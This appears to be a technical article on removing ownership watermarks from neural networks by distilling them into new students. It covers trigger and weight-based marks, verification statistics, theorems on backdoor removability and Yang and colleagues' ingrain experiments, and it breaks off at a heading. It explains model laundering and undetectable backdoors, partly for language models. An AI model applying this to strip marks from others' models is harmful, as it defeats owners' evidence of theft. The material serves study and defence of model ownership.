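# Distilling a watermarked model into a new network to remove its ownership marks

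## Ownership marks, distillation and how success is measured

An ownership mark, usually called a watermark, is a signal that a developer hides in a neural network to recognise copies later. Distillation trains a new network to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. Someone who has a marked network and wants to use it without the owner being able to prove where it came from can distil it into a new network, hoping to transfer its abilities without the mark. Yang, Dang and Chang (2019), in *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking*, reported that this worked against the marks of the time. Researchers have since built marks meant to withstand distillation, with mixed results.

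### What an owner marks, and why

A neural network consists of layers of units that do simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant, applies a simple non-linear function (a common one replaces negative values with zero) and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights. The weights and the architecture, which is the layout of the layers, make up the model. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model, copy it or alter it.

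A network's outputs are the numbers its last layer produces for a given input. An image classifier produces one score, called a logit, for each class, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A language model does the same for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and it generates text by repeatedly drawing the next token from these probabilities.

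Trained models are expensive to produce but easy to copy. *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017), which describes its scheme as the first of its kind, cites image networks that took several weeks to train on the best hardware of the day. A customer who buys a model may resell it. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem for developers who publish a language model's weights under a restrictive licence. Someone can ignore the licence and offer the model through a paid API, where outsiders see only its answers. A mark does not prevent such misuse, but it gives the owner evidence afterwards. If the owner gives each recipient a differently marked copy, as Uchida and colleagues suggest, the mark can also show which recipient leaked the model.

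### Two families of mark

A weight-based mark sits in the parameters or internal activations, and the owner reads it by inspecting them. In the scheme of Uchida and colleagues the owner picks one layer of an image network, averages its filters into a single list of numbers $w$, and keeps a secret matrix $X$ of random numbers with one row per bit of the message. To read bit $j$, the owner multiplies row $j$ of the matrix with the list and looks at the sign:

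$$b_j = 1 \text{ if } \sum_i X_{ji} w_i \ge 0, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

The owner writes the message by adding a term to the ordinary training loss, a penalty that grows when bits come out wrong. Large networks have many sets of weights that perform about equally well, and the penalty steers training towards one that also encodes the message. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers wrote 256 bits into a list of 576 averaged weights. The marked network had a test error of 7.97 percent, against 8.04 percent for an unmarked one, and the message remained complete after they deleted 65 percent of the parameters.

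The method requires the owner to have access to the suspect model's weights. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) notes that this limits its use when the model runs behind an API.

A trigger-based mark avoids the problem because the owner reads it from the model's answers. It is a backdoor, a hidden rule that gives certain inputs prearranged and usually wrong outputs. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) collected 100 abstract images, assigned each a random class (one swirl of shapes was labelled "automobile") and added two of them to every batch of training data. A model's trigger accuracy is the share of secret inputs on which it gives the prearranged answers. The marked CIFAR-10 network scored 100 percent, and an unmarked network scored 7 percent. With CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, an unmarked network scored 1 percent. On ordinary CIFAR-10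 photographs, the marked network's accuracy was 93.81 percent, slightly above the unmarked network's 93.42 percent. Language models can carry the same kind of mark if the owner fine-tunes them to give a fixed reply to a secret query.

### Distillation step by step

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) built on earlier work to introduce the now standard form of distillation. The aim was to compress a large, slow model into a small one that takes little compute to run, not to steal a model. The existing model is called the teacher and the new one the student.

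1. Choose a set of inputs. It can be the teacher's original training data or other data of the same sort, and it needs no labels.
2. Run the teacher on every input and record its outputs.
3. Set up a student with random weights, then adjust them by gradient descent until its outputs on those inputs come close to the recorded ones.

Distillation does not copy weights from the teacher to the student, so the two can have different architectures. In fine-tuning, the new owner continues training the original weights, and much of the information in them tends to remain.

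The recorded outputs are usually probabilities that a setting called the temperature has softened. If $z_i$ is the score for class $i$, the softmax function with temperature $T$ gives it the probability

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary output. A higher temperature shrinks the gaps between the scores and spreads the probability more evenly. Suppose a picture of a BMW gets the scores 8 for "car", 3 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". At temperature 1 the probabilities are 99.3, 0.7 and 0.03 percent. At temperature 4 they are 70, 20 and 10 percent, so the wrong answers have enough probability for their order to affect the student's training.

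The student's loss has two parts. Write $p_i$ for the teacher's softened probabilities, $q_i$ for the student's at the same temperature, and $y$ for the true class where somebody knows it. With a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$L = \alpha\, T^2 \Big(-\sum_i p_i \log q_i\Big) + (1-\alpha)\big(-\log q_y^{(T=1)}\big).$$

The first part, a cross-entropy, is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second part is the ordinary training loss on true labels and is omitted when there are no labels. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with considerably less weight on the second part. Softening shrinks the gradients of the first part by about $1/T^2$, so multiplying that part by $T^2$ keeps the balance between the two steady when the temperature changes.

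The derivative of the unscaled first part of the loss with respect to the student's score $z_i$ is $(q_i - p_i)/T$, so each training step raises the scores of classes to which the student gives less probability than the teacher does and lowers the others. At very high temperatures, and with both sets of scores centred on zero, the derivative approaches $(z_i - v_i)/(NT^2)$, where $v_i$ is the teacher's score and $N$ is the number of classes, so the student learns to copy the teacher's raw scores.

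Soft probabilities give a student network more information than labels, which give only the correct class. For one handwritten 2, the teacher's output might put the chance of a 3 at one in a million and the chance of a 7 at one in a billion, while for another 2 these might be reversed. The student can learn from these differences which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a big network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one trained on labels alone made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the big one's soft outputs at temperature 20.

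In another test in the same paper, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training inputs. After they corrected a single constant, the student's bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned to do this from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. A student can therefore pick up behaviour on inputs that never appear in its training set, so a mark may survive distillation even if the student never sees the secret images.

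How much the student inherits from the teacher depends on which of the teacher's outputs it is trained on. Logit distillation uses the full set of output probabilities. Sequence distillation, which is used for language models, uses only text sampled from the teacher. The equivalent for a classifier uses only the top label.

Laundering means distilling a marked model one already has into a student so that the student no longer shows the mark. Extraction means building a copy of a model using only the answers its API returns, without access to its weights.

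### When a removal counts as successful

Removing a mark is trivial if the model no longer has to work, since one can set all its weights to zero, as Adi and colleagues point out. Training a good unmarked model from scratch with plenty of labelled data would not prove much either, because anyone who could do that would not need the stolen model. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), which compares eleven marking schemes for image classifiers, therefore limits the remover's supply of labelled data and requires the student to meet two conditions. Its accuracy on the ordinary task may be at most five percentage points below that of the marked model, and the mark must score below the threshold at which a verifier would recognise it. The score is trigger accuracy for a trigger-based mark and the share of message bits recovered correctly for a weight-based one. The five-point limit is a convention,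 and it is generous for commercial products in which a single point of accuracy matters.

*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues, 2026) reports both mark removal and accuracy loss. The researchers embedded 50 secret inputs with prearranged labels in ordinary neural networks for four tasks. After fine-tuning, the networks still matched 49.7 to 50 of those labels on average. The researchers then trained new networks of the same design only on the marked networks' predicted labels for new data. These students lost between 0.9 and 4.7 points of accuracy, and their matches fell to between 3 and 7.7 out of 50, about what chance would give. By the five-point rule, all four removals succeed. The paper mainly studies a lighter kind of classifier that stores one long vector per class. Distillation removed the mark from these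 classifiers just as completely, but the students lost 6 to 7 points on a spoken-letter task. The same rule would count those removals as failures, even though no verifier could have found the mark.

### A worked verification test

Suppose an owner has 100 secret images and a suspect classifier with ten classes. An unmarked model should match each prearranged label with probability 0.1. One match is therefore worth almost nothing, and *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) makes the general point that a single query cannot deliver a false-positive rate below, say, one in ten thousand. The owner has to count matches over the whole set. If the matches are independent, their number $M$ follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of at least $m$ by luck is

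$$P(M \ge m) = \sum_{j=m}^{100} \binom{100}{j}\, 0.1^{j}\, 0.9^{100-j}.$$

The expected number is 10 and the standard deviation 3. The sum gives:

| Matches out of 100 | Probability that an unmarked model reaches it |
|---|---|
| 16 or more | 4.0 percent |
| 19 or more | 0.46 percent |
| 21 or more | 0.08 percent |
| 28 or more | about 1 in 3 million |

Sixteen matches would pass the 5 percent level common in science, but an owner who screened a thousand innocent models at that level would wrongly accuse about forty of them. A threshold of 21 is more defensible, and 28 matches virtually rules out chance if the assumptions hold. A copy can therefore lose most of its mark and still be identified. Smaller trigger sets require a higher share of matches. For 50 triggers and ten classes, Poursiami and colleagues need 11 matches at the 1 percent level and 14 at 0.1 percent. Accidental matches are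 much rarer in language models. *Mark Your LLM* (2025), which uses the same formula, puts the probability of an accidental match below 0.01. Even at 0.01, the probability of getting six or more matches in 100 by chance would be below 0.1 percent.

The weakest part of this calculation is its assumption that an unmarked model's answers to the secret images are independent of one another. The images look like nothing in the training data, and Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found across eight datasets that networks' outputs tend to drift towards one constant answer as inputs become less familiar. In the extreme case, an unmarked model would answer "frog" to all 100 images. If the owner had given every image the same label, the model would score either 0 or 100, and it would get a perfect score by chance about one time in ten, while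 the binomial formula gives odds of one in $10^{100}$. Real models are less extreme, but the effect shows in the thresholds that Lukas and colleagues measured on unmarked CIFAR-10 models, which were about 15 matches in 100 for randomly labelled images and up to 49 for one scheme with a shared label.

Choosing the labels at random fixes most of this problem. If the owner draws each label independently of the others and of the suspect model, even a model that always answers "frog" matches each label with probability 0.1, because the labels themselves are random. Poursiami and colleagues tested this with 36,000 trials per dataset, using unmarked models and models marked with other keys, and the false-positive rates were close to those given by the formula.

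That guarantee, however, covers only the drawing of the labels. Once the owner has fixed a set, the results of innocent models on it are not independent, because the models learn from similar data and tend to make similar mistakes. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found positive correlations between the errors of different models throughout, including on CIFAR-10. If one innocent model happens to score 20 on a set, the next will probably score high too, so an owner should test the set on several independently trained models before accusing anybody.

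A dishonest owner can exploit the same regularity. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, built secret sets from adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that fool one network and often fool others as well. Independent models, including the one behind Amazon's Rekognition service, then matched marks they had never carried. Adi and colleagues recommend publishing a timestamped cryptographic commitment to the secret set, which stops an owner from inventing a set after seeing the suspect model's outputs. It does not stop this attack, because the owner prepares the adversarial examples beforehand.

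Some verifiers therefore take the threshold from real models instead of a formula, and Liu and colleagues describe three ways to do this. Using the highest score among independently trained models catches most copies but risks accusing innocent developers. Using the lowest score among known copies of a marked model protects innocent developers but misses lightly altered copies. The average over both groups lies in between, and they consider it the most sensible choice in practice. The formal scheme of Adi and colleagues is stricter than the binomial test and accepts a claim only if nearly all the triggers match. It would clear a student with 28 matches out of 100, which the binomial test would identify as a copy.

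## Formal reasons a student may lose or keep a mark

### Marks in the weights

A student trained from fresh random weights does not inherit a weight-based mark. In the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, the owner reads the message by multiplying a secret random matrix by a list of averaged weights from one chosen layer. If the student has a different architecture, that layer may not exist, or the list may have the wrong length for the matrix. If the architecture is the same, the owner can do the multiplication but gets noise. Nothing in the student's training rewards the message, so each bit is correct with probability one half. About 128 of 256 bits will match, with a standard deviation of 8, the same as for an unrelated model.

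The student copies the teacher's outputs, which depend on the marked weights, but different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with all their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged but reorders numbers in the owner's list. Even a student that matched the teacher on every possible input could therefore have a list that encodes a different message.

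The argument requires the student's weights to be initialized independently of the teacher's. Distilling into a copy of the marked weights is in effect fine-tuning them, and a separate theorem covers the special case of a student that starts from the same initial weights as the teacher.

### The coverage bound

Distillation copies a model's behaviour, and a trigger-based mark is part of that behaviour, so the mark's construction alone does not determine whether the student keeps it. A simple count shows that a good overall match between student and teacher guarantees little about whether the mark survives.

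Suppose the student disagrees with the teacher on a fraction $d$ of the queries, and trigger inputs make up a fraction $e$ of them. Let $t$ be the share of triggers on which the two disagree and $r$ the share of other queries on which they do. Then

$$d = e\,t + (1-e)\,r \;\ge\; e\,t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t \le \min(1,\, d/e).$$

Suppose the student disagrees with the watermarked model on a fraction $d = 0.05$ of queries, and a fraction $e = 0.001$ of queries are triggers. Then $d/e = 50$, so the upper bound on the disagreement rate among triggers is 1, which rules out nothing. Among 100,000 queries there are 100 triggers and 5,000 disagreements, so the student can get every trigger wrong and the other 4,900 disagreements can fall on ordinary queries. To guarantee 90 percent agreement on triggers, $d/e$ must be at most 0.1, so $d$ can be at most 0.0001, or ten disagreements in 100,000 queries.

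A verifier can accept a match rate below 90 percent. With 100 triggers and ten classes, 21 matches is a defensible threshold. But guaranteeing 21 matches requires $d$ to be at most 0.00079, assuming the teacher answers every trigger as arranged. Even the most accurate copies that Poursiami and colleagues trained lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, so they must have disagreed with their teachers on at least 0.9 percent of the test inputs, more than ten times the limit on $d$.

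The same arithmetic applies to logit distillation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the gap between the teacher's and student's output probabilities, and is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. If it averages $D$ over all queries, and a fraction $e$ of those queries are triggers, it averages at most $D/e$ over the triggers.

In laundering, $e$ is often zero, because the remover does not know the triggers and ordinary data do not contain them. The bound then sets no limit. The underlying reason, according to *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), is that a rule that acts only on a trigger does not change the teacher's output probabilities when the trigger is absent. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) gives a similar explanation for its finding that standard backdoors in language models did not reliably transfer to students distilled on clean data.

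Still, the bound allows a mark to be lost but does not guarantee it. It limits disagreement only on the queries, and the student's behaviour on other inputs depends on how it generalises. For the handwritten 3s that Hinton and colleagues withheld from their student, $e$ was zero, yet agreement was high.

A proof implies that a student would lose one kind of backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, built it from a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier gives the answer the key holder wants whenever the input contains a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find any input on which the altered and original classifiers differ, provided the signature scheme is secure. The paper presents this as an attack on customers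 who outsource training, but an owner could use the same method to mark a model. Distillation would then remove the mark, because the marked model would almost certainly answer any queries the remover chose just as the unmarked model would, and the student would be the same as one trained on the unmarked model. Yet the backdoor persists when the altered classifier is trained further by gradient descent, so resistance to fine-tuning is not evidence of resistance to distillation.

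### Why nobody can securely mark a learnable function

Cryptographers have studied this problem for computer programs in general. A marking algorithm takes a program and returns a version that computes nearly the same function and carries a mark. A detection algorithm looks for the mark. The scheme is secure if no efficient adversary can turn the marked program into an unmarked one that still works. Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues (2015), in *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities*, observed that no such scheme can exist for functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from queries. The reasoning, in a simple form, is this:

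1. The original program and the marked one differ on a negligible fraction of inputs, meaning a fraction that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the secret key gets longer.
2. The remover runs the learning algorithm on the marked program. It makes only polynomially many queries, so if it draws them at random they almost certainly miss every input on which the programs differ.
3. The algorithm has then received exactly the answers that the original would have given, and it outputs the program it would have learned from the original.
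4. A detector that found a mark in this program would also find one in a program learned from the unmarked original, which would be a false positive. A reliable detector therefore finds nothing, and the remover has a working copy.

If the algorithm chooses its queries instead of drawing them at random, the argument also needs those choices to miss the altered inputs.

The main result of the same paper concerns pseudorandom functions, which nobody can learn from queries because no efficient observer can distinguish their outputs from random ones. Cohen and colleagues constructed a mark for such functions that no efficient adversary can remove by any method while keeping the program correct on even a small fraction of inputs. They assume indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that two programs of equal size that compute the same function look alike once scrambled.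 They also have to let the marked program err on a negligible fraction of inputs, because under that assumption an earlier theorem rules out marks that preserve a function perfectly.

Neural networks seem to have marks that can be removed, because their owners trained them on examples and someone with comparable data and computing power could do the same. How far the theorem applies to neural networks depends on its assumptions, though.

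A student only approximates its teacher, but that alone does not preserve the mark. Step 4 requires a student good enough for the remover's purposes, so the argument still holds if the remover accepts losing a few points of accuracy. Step 1 is more doubtful, because training a mark into a network changes weights that the network also uses for ordinary inputs. The marked network and an unmarked one may therefore differ on a noticeable share of normal queries even when they are equally accurate. Those differences may carry some of the mark to the student, and designers of entangled marks deliberately enlarge them.

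*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) replaces the word "negligible" with a number. An attacker alters a function on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, including one trigger drawn at random, and a defender must decide whether a given input is the trigger. The defender can draw $m$ random inputs, record the suspect model's answers, use them to predict the correct answer to the given input, and take a majority vote over several repetitions. This works if $m$ is much larger than the VC dimension of the class of functions (the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way), so that the prediction is accurate, and much smaller than $1/\varepsilon$, so that the sample misses the altered inputs. Both conditions can hold only if $\varepsilon$ is far below one over the VC dimension, and the paper proves that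 no defence does substantially better. The same two conditions apply to a student, which needs enough queries to learn the task but few enough to miss the marked inputs.

Large networks can have VC dimensions in the millions, which would restrict the guarantee to extremely rare triggers. In practice, networks learn from far fewer examples than this theory requires, so the condition is probably too strict. The theorem also assumes the trigger comes from the normal data, whereas many owners pick secret inputs that look nothing like that data. Christiano and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence can work for all functions that polynomial-size circuits can compute.

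Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for some simple functions, one can remove a backdoor without finding it first. Any function of $n$ bits is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends only on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. If the true labels are close to a function whose non-zero weights are all large, such as a shallow decision tree, any accurate model must put substantial weight on the same parities, whatever else its maker has hidden in it. The remover queries the model only to learn which parities matter, and estimates their weights from fresh labelled examples. The resulting function is essentially independent of the backdoor. However, the proof assumes that inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, which photographs and sentences are not.

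### How much effort the remover can afford

Some polynomial-time computations are too long for anyone to run in practice, so owners can hope for protection against opponents with limited computing power. To establish such protection, Adi and colleagues call a backdoor persistent if any algorithm that removes it from an accurate model in a given time could also turn an arbitrary model, even a useless one, into an accurate model in the same time. Removing the backdoor then takes at least as long as training from scratch. They prove that a mark built from persistent backdoors and cryptographic commitments is safe against anyone with much less time than training takes. They concede that somebody with enough time and labels can always train a new model.

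The theorem assumes that persistent backdoors exist. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) objects that nobody had proved this for the neural networks in question, and reports an attack that removed the mark without access to true labels in about the time it takes to train a network. Distillation into a fresh student can take that long too, in which case the theorem does not guarantee that the mark survives.

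A secure mark can still be possible for a learnable task if the remover's computing power is limited. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) proves this for a specially built family of tasks with VC dimension $d$. The owner can learn a classifier with error $\epsilon$ using a circuit of size proportional to $d/\epsilon$, while the remover's circuit has size only $d/100$, which is too small to learn an accurate classifier. The remover is like someone who can copy a large model but lacks the computing power to train one, so the result offers little protection against a company with its own computing cluster.

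### The information-theoretic analysis

The theorems so far are about the number of queries and computing steps. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, ask instead how much information about the mark a network has to keep. They measure this with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$.

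Let $X$ be an ordinary input with label $Y$, let $X_w$ be a secret input with prearranged label $Y_w$, and let $S$ be the representation that the network computes from an input. The remover's problem is then

$$\min_S \; I(S(X_w);Y_w) \quad\text{subject to}\quad I(S(X);Y) \ge \gamma\, I(X;Y),$$

with $\gamma$ close to 1. In words, the remover wants a representation that reveals as little as possible about the mark while keeping nearly all the information about the task.

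The paper's first result on removal assumes that secret inputs never occur among ordinary ones. Under this assumption, some optimal representation for the task contains no information about the mark. One example is the best representation for ordinary inputs, modified to have the same value on every secret input. The modification doesn't affect performance on the task because it doesn't change how any ordinary input is represented.

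Like the coverage bound, this proves only that a clean student could exist, not that distillation will produce one. It allows $S$ to be any function, and a remover who does not know the secret inputs cannot calculate the quantity to be minimised. The assumption also holds more widely than the paper's examples suggest. Hu and colleagues count rotated photographs as close to normal data, but if the normal data contain no photographs rotated that way, the proposition covers them as well as abstract images.

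The argument for secret inputs close to normal data is based on how networks generalise. A network can handle an abstract swirl with features that serve no other purpose, but a rotated cat activates many of the features it needs for upright cats, so suppressing the response to the rotated cat risks damaging those features. Hu and colleagues found this pattern in tests on CIFAR-10, using a detector set to a false-positive rate of 5 percent. After distillation, the detector recognised 20 percent of students when the secret inputs were abstract images and 10 percent when they were pictures with a logo. For two marks with inputs close to normal data, it recognised 80 and 100 percent, but these marks had lowered the teachers' accuracy by 3.1 and 17.7 points.

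Their second result offers a reason for that cost. Let $\hat Y$ be the label that the network outputs, $Y_{\text{sem}}$ the true class of the image and $C$ the number of classes, and suppose that the owner chooses $Y_w$ independently of the true class. Then

$$I(\hat Y; Y_w \mid Y_{\text{sem}}) \;\le\; \log C - I(\hat Y; Y_{\text{sem}}).$$

The two information terms add up to the total information that $\hat Y$ carries about the true class and the mark together. One label out of $C$ can carry at most $\log C$, which is 3.32 bits for ten equally common classes. A perfect classifier uses all of this for the task, leaving none for the mark. For example, if the mark requires labeling a rotated cat "frog", a network cannot give that label and also correctly label the image "cat".

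Strictly, the conflict arises only on the inputs that carry the mark, and a few hundred wrong answers among millions of possible images would hardly affect overall accuracy. Accuracy suffers when the wrong answers spread to similar ordinary images. An experiment with 250 rotated images from one CIFAR-10 class illustrates this. The unmarked network had an accuracy of 93.83 percent and a trigger accuracy of 9.20 percent.

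| Labels on the secret images | Accuracy of marked network | Its trigger accuracy | Student's trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed wrong class | 82.52% | 95.47% | 46.53% |
| Random classes | 91.55% | 92.27% | 13.07% |

The fixed label lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, roughly what a ten-class network would lose by misclassifying one entire class. The network had probably learned to give the wrong label to ordinary members of that class too, which would also explain why much of the mark reached the student through ordinary queries. Random labels lowered accuracy less, and their mark almost vanished in the student. But that student's accuracy was 85.32 percent, 6.2 points below its teacher's, so this would not be a successful removal under the five-point rule of Lukas and colleagues.

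The bound applies to a verifier who sees only the top label. Hu and colleagues therefore propose to read the mark from the probabilities of the other classes. A secret key divides these classes into two groups, and for each secret input, the group with the higher average probability determines one bit, so the top label can stay correct. The mark lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points, and the detector identified every distilled student on three image datasets. When students learned from top labels alone, detection on CIFAR-100 fell to 55 percent, but their accuracy fell from 75.6 to 52.5 percent.

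### What proofs leave to experiment

None of these theorems predicts how a student trained by gradient descent will respond to inputs it never saw. *Watermarking Graph Neural Networks based on Backdoor Attacks* (2021) found that trigger-based marks survived distillation in networks that classify graphs and their nodes, and that trigger accuracy rose slightly on node classification. The coverage bound is compatible with both this result and the disappearance of backdoors from language models. Experiments also have to measure how much a mark changes the teacher's answers to ordinary queries, since the impossibility argument assumes that it changes almost none of them. The argument suggests a control in which an unmarked teacher is distilled with the same queries and the two students' trigger accuracy is compared. If the marked teacher's student scores no higher than the control, it has not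 inherited a detectable mark.

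## The first distillation tests on image classifiers

Yang and colleagues ran this control in 2019, in one of the first experiments to distill marked image classifiers into new networks. They tested five existing marks and one of their own, called ingrain. A journal version with two more authors appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* in early 2026.

### Five marks on two small datasets

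For MNIST, the teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units (about 2.4 million weights), and the student had two of 800 (about 1.3 million). For CIFAR-10, the teacher had four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. The student had three, and its layers at the end were slightly narrower. Every student started from random weights.

The researchers trained the teachers on 80 percent of the training images and kept the other 20 percent for distillation, which left the remover a fair amount of labelled data, either 12,000 digits or 10,000 photographs. The students learned from both the teacher's softened probabilities and the true labels. The results include students of unmarked teachers but no network trained only on the held-back images and their true labels, so we can't tell how much the remover gained from having the teacher.

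Four of the five existing marks were weight-based. One stored the message in the least significant digits of the weights, one in their signs, and one in a correlation between the weights and a secret list. The fourth was Uchida and colleagues' scheme. The fifth mark was trigger-based. The owner generated 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 images, each by a random walk that started at the centre of a blank picture and coloured one pixel per step, then gave them arbitrary labels and mixed them into the training data.

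To compare the marks on one scale, Yang and colleagues corrected each score for guessing. If $A$ is the share of labels or bits that come out right and $c$ the number of possible values (ten for a ten-class trigger, two for a bit), the normalised score is

$$\hat A = \max\left(\frac{A - 1/c}{1 - 1/c},\; 0\right).$$

A perfect mark scores 1, and anything at or below chance scores 0. On MNIST, with 1,000 triggers, the scores were:

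| Mark | Before | Distillation | Pruning | Rounding | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least significant digits | 1.00 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Signs | 1.00 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Correlation | 0.99 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Uchida and colleagues | 0.80 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Triggers | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The zeros for the weight-based marks are expected, because the students start with fresh weights, and Yang and colleagues ran their detailed distillation tests only on trigger-based marks. The last row is more surprising, because distillation removed the mark without lowering accuracy, while deleting 40 percent of the weights, rounding the weights or training the model further left every trigger answer in place. The student classified 98.4 percent of the test digits correctly, the same as the student of an unmarked teacher.

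### Why the triggers disappeared

Yang and colleagues attribute the watermark's disappearance to how networks learn triggers. A random image with an arbitrary label shares no pattern with digits or photographs, so a network can only memorise it. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) had found that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise noise. Yang and colleagues saw the same order on CIFAR-10, where their network learned the photographs before the 1,000 triggers. They concluded that the trigger answers depend on weights and connections largely independent of those used for classification. A student only has to reproduce the classification, so nothing leads it to learn the trigger answers.

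The order of learning shows when a network memorises the triggers, but not where in the network it does so. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, describes experiments in which only the last layers seemed to memorise, while the earlier ones kept general features that wrong labels hardly disturbed. It also reports that networks that generalise develop similar deep layers, whereas networks that memorise the same data do so in different ways. If that holds for triggers, two networks that classify photographs equally well may respond to a random walk in entirely different ways.

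### Ingrain

If separation is the weakness, the owner should tie the mark to the task. Ingrain does this with a second network, the ingrainer, which has the same architecture as the classifier. The owner trains it on nothing but the triggers and their labels, then freezes it. It has never seen a digit, so its answers to digits are useless as classifications, but they come from weights that encode the triggers. The owner then trains the classifier to get the digits right and, at the same time, to agree somewhat with the ingrainer about them. For each training image $x$ with true label $y$, the loss is

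$$\mathcal{L}(F(x), y) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}(F_T(x), G(x)),$$

where $F$ is the classifier, $F_T$ its output softened at temperature 10, $G$ the ingrainer, and $\mathcal{L}$ the usual classification loss. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the ingrainer pulls. The owner also adds the triggers themselves to the training data, so with $\lambda = 0$ the method reduces to the ordinary trigger-based mark.

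In effect, the owner distils the ingrainer into the classifier before anybody distils the classifier into a student. The classifier's probabilities for ordinary digits then reflect some of the ingrainer's behaviour, and a student that copies them may learn enough of it to respond to the triggers too. Hinton and colleagues' student generalised in a comparable way when it recognised 3s without having seen any in training. Yang and colleagues expect ordinary images to activate some of the connections used to memorise the triggers, but they do not prove that this happens, and they leave better ingrainer designs to later work.

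The table gives results for 1,000 triggers and distillation at temperature 5, with the normalised scores converted back into numbers of matching answers. An unmarked model should match about 100.

| Teacher | MNIST: accuracy of teacher / student | MNIST: student's matches | CIFAR-10: accuracy of teacher / student | CIFAR-10: student's matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 98% / 98.4% | 116 | 84% / 81.7% | 105 |
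| Triggers only | 98% / 98.4% | 132 | 83% / 81.6% | 129 |
| Ingrain, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 97% / 97.0% | 306 | 82% / 79.0% | 108 |
| Ingrain, $\lambda = 1$ | 96% / 96.5% | 344 | 81% / 77.2% | 179 |
| Ingrain, $\lambda = 2$ | 95% / 96.0% | 367 | 79% / 75.5% | 217 |
| Ingrain, $\lambda = 8$ | 93% / 95.5% | 406 | 71% / 72.4% | 263 |

On MNIST, the student inherited a clear mark even at the lightest setting. On CIFAR-10, that setting left no detectable mark in the student, and the owner had to use $\lambda = 1$ and give up three points of accuracy to get 179 matches.

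Yang and colleagues report that the students lost 1.3 to 2.6 points of accuracy on MNIST, but the owner's model lost one to five points on MNIST and two to thirteen on CIFAR-10. With $\lambda = 8$ and a distillation temperature of 15, the CIFAR-10 student reached 76.3 percent, five points better than its teacher, presumably because it had also trained on true labels. It still matched 191 triggers. An owner who used these settings would be selling a less accurate model than a thief could distill from it, though the thief's copy would be recognisable.

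### What a score of 0.23 is worth

The summary of results gives ingrain a score of 0.23 after distillation on MNIST, which sounds as if the student had lost three quarters of the mark. Undoing the normalisation gives

$$A = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.23 = 0.307,$$

or 307 matches in 1,000 (the table's 306 comes from the unrounded score of 0.229). Chance would give 100, with a standard deviation of 9.5. The student is almost 22 standard deviations above that, and the binomial formula puts the probability below 1 in $10^{70}$. That number again assumes independent answers, so the control is more persuasive. Students of the unmarked teacher matched between 116 and 118 of the same triggers at the three temperatures tested. An owner with only 100 of these triggers would still expect about 31 matches, above the 28 that the binomial test treats as virtually conclusive.

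The control matters just as much for the ordinary trigger-based mark. The first table simplifies its score to zero, but the detailed results give 0.036, or 132 matches. By the binomial formula, an innocent model would get that many matches only about 0.07 percent of the time, so an owner who trusted the formula would claim a detection. But the unmarked control scored 116, and two independent runs could easily differ by 16. The excess appears at all three temperatures, so it may be a faint trace of the mark. But all three students came from the same marked teacher, so it may equally be a quirk of that teacher.

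Normalised scores are also hard to compare between trigger sets of different sizes. For $m$ triggers and $c$ classes, a score of $\hat A$ lies

$$z = \hat A\,\sqrt{m\,(c-1)}$$

standard deviations above chance. On MNIST with $\lambda = 8$, the score fell from 0.34 with 1,000 triggers to 0.146 with 5,000, which looks like a much weaker mark. The formula gives 32 standard deviations for the first and 31 for the second, so the evidence is about equally strong. On CIFAR-10 with 10,000 triggers the same setting scored 0.018, apparently next to nothing, and yet that is 5.4 standard deviations above chance.

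### Student size

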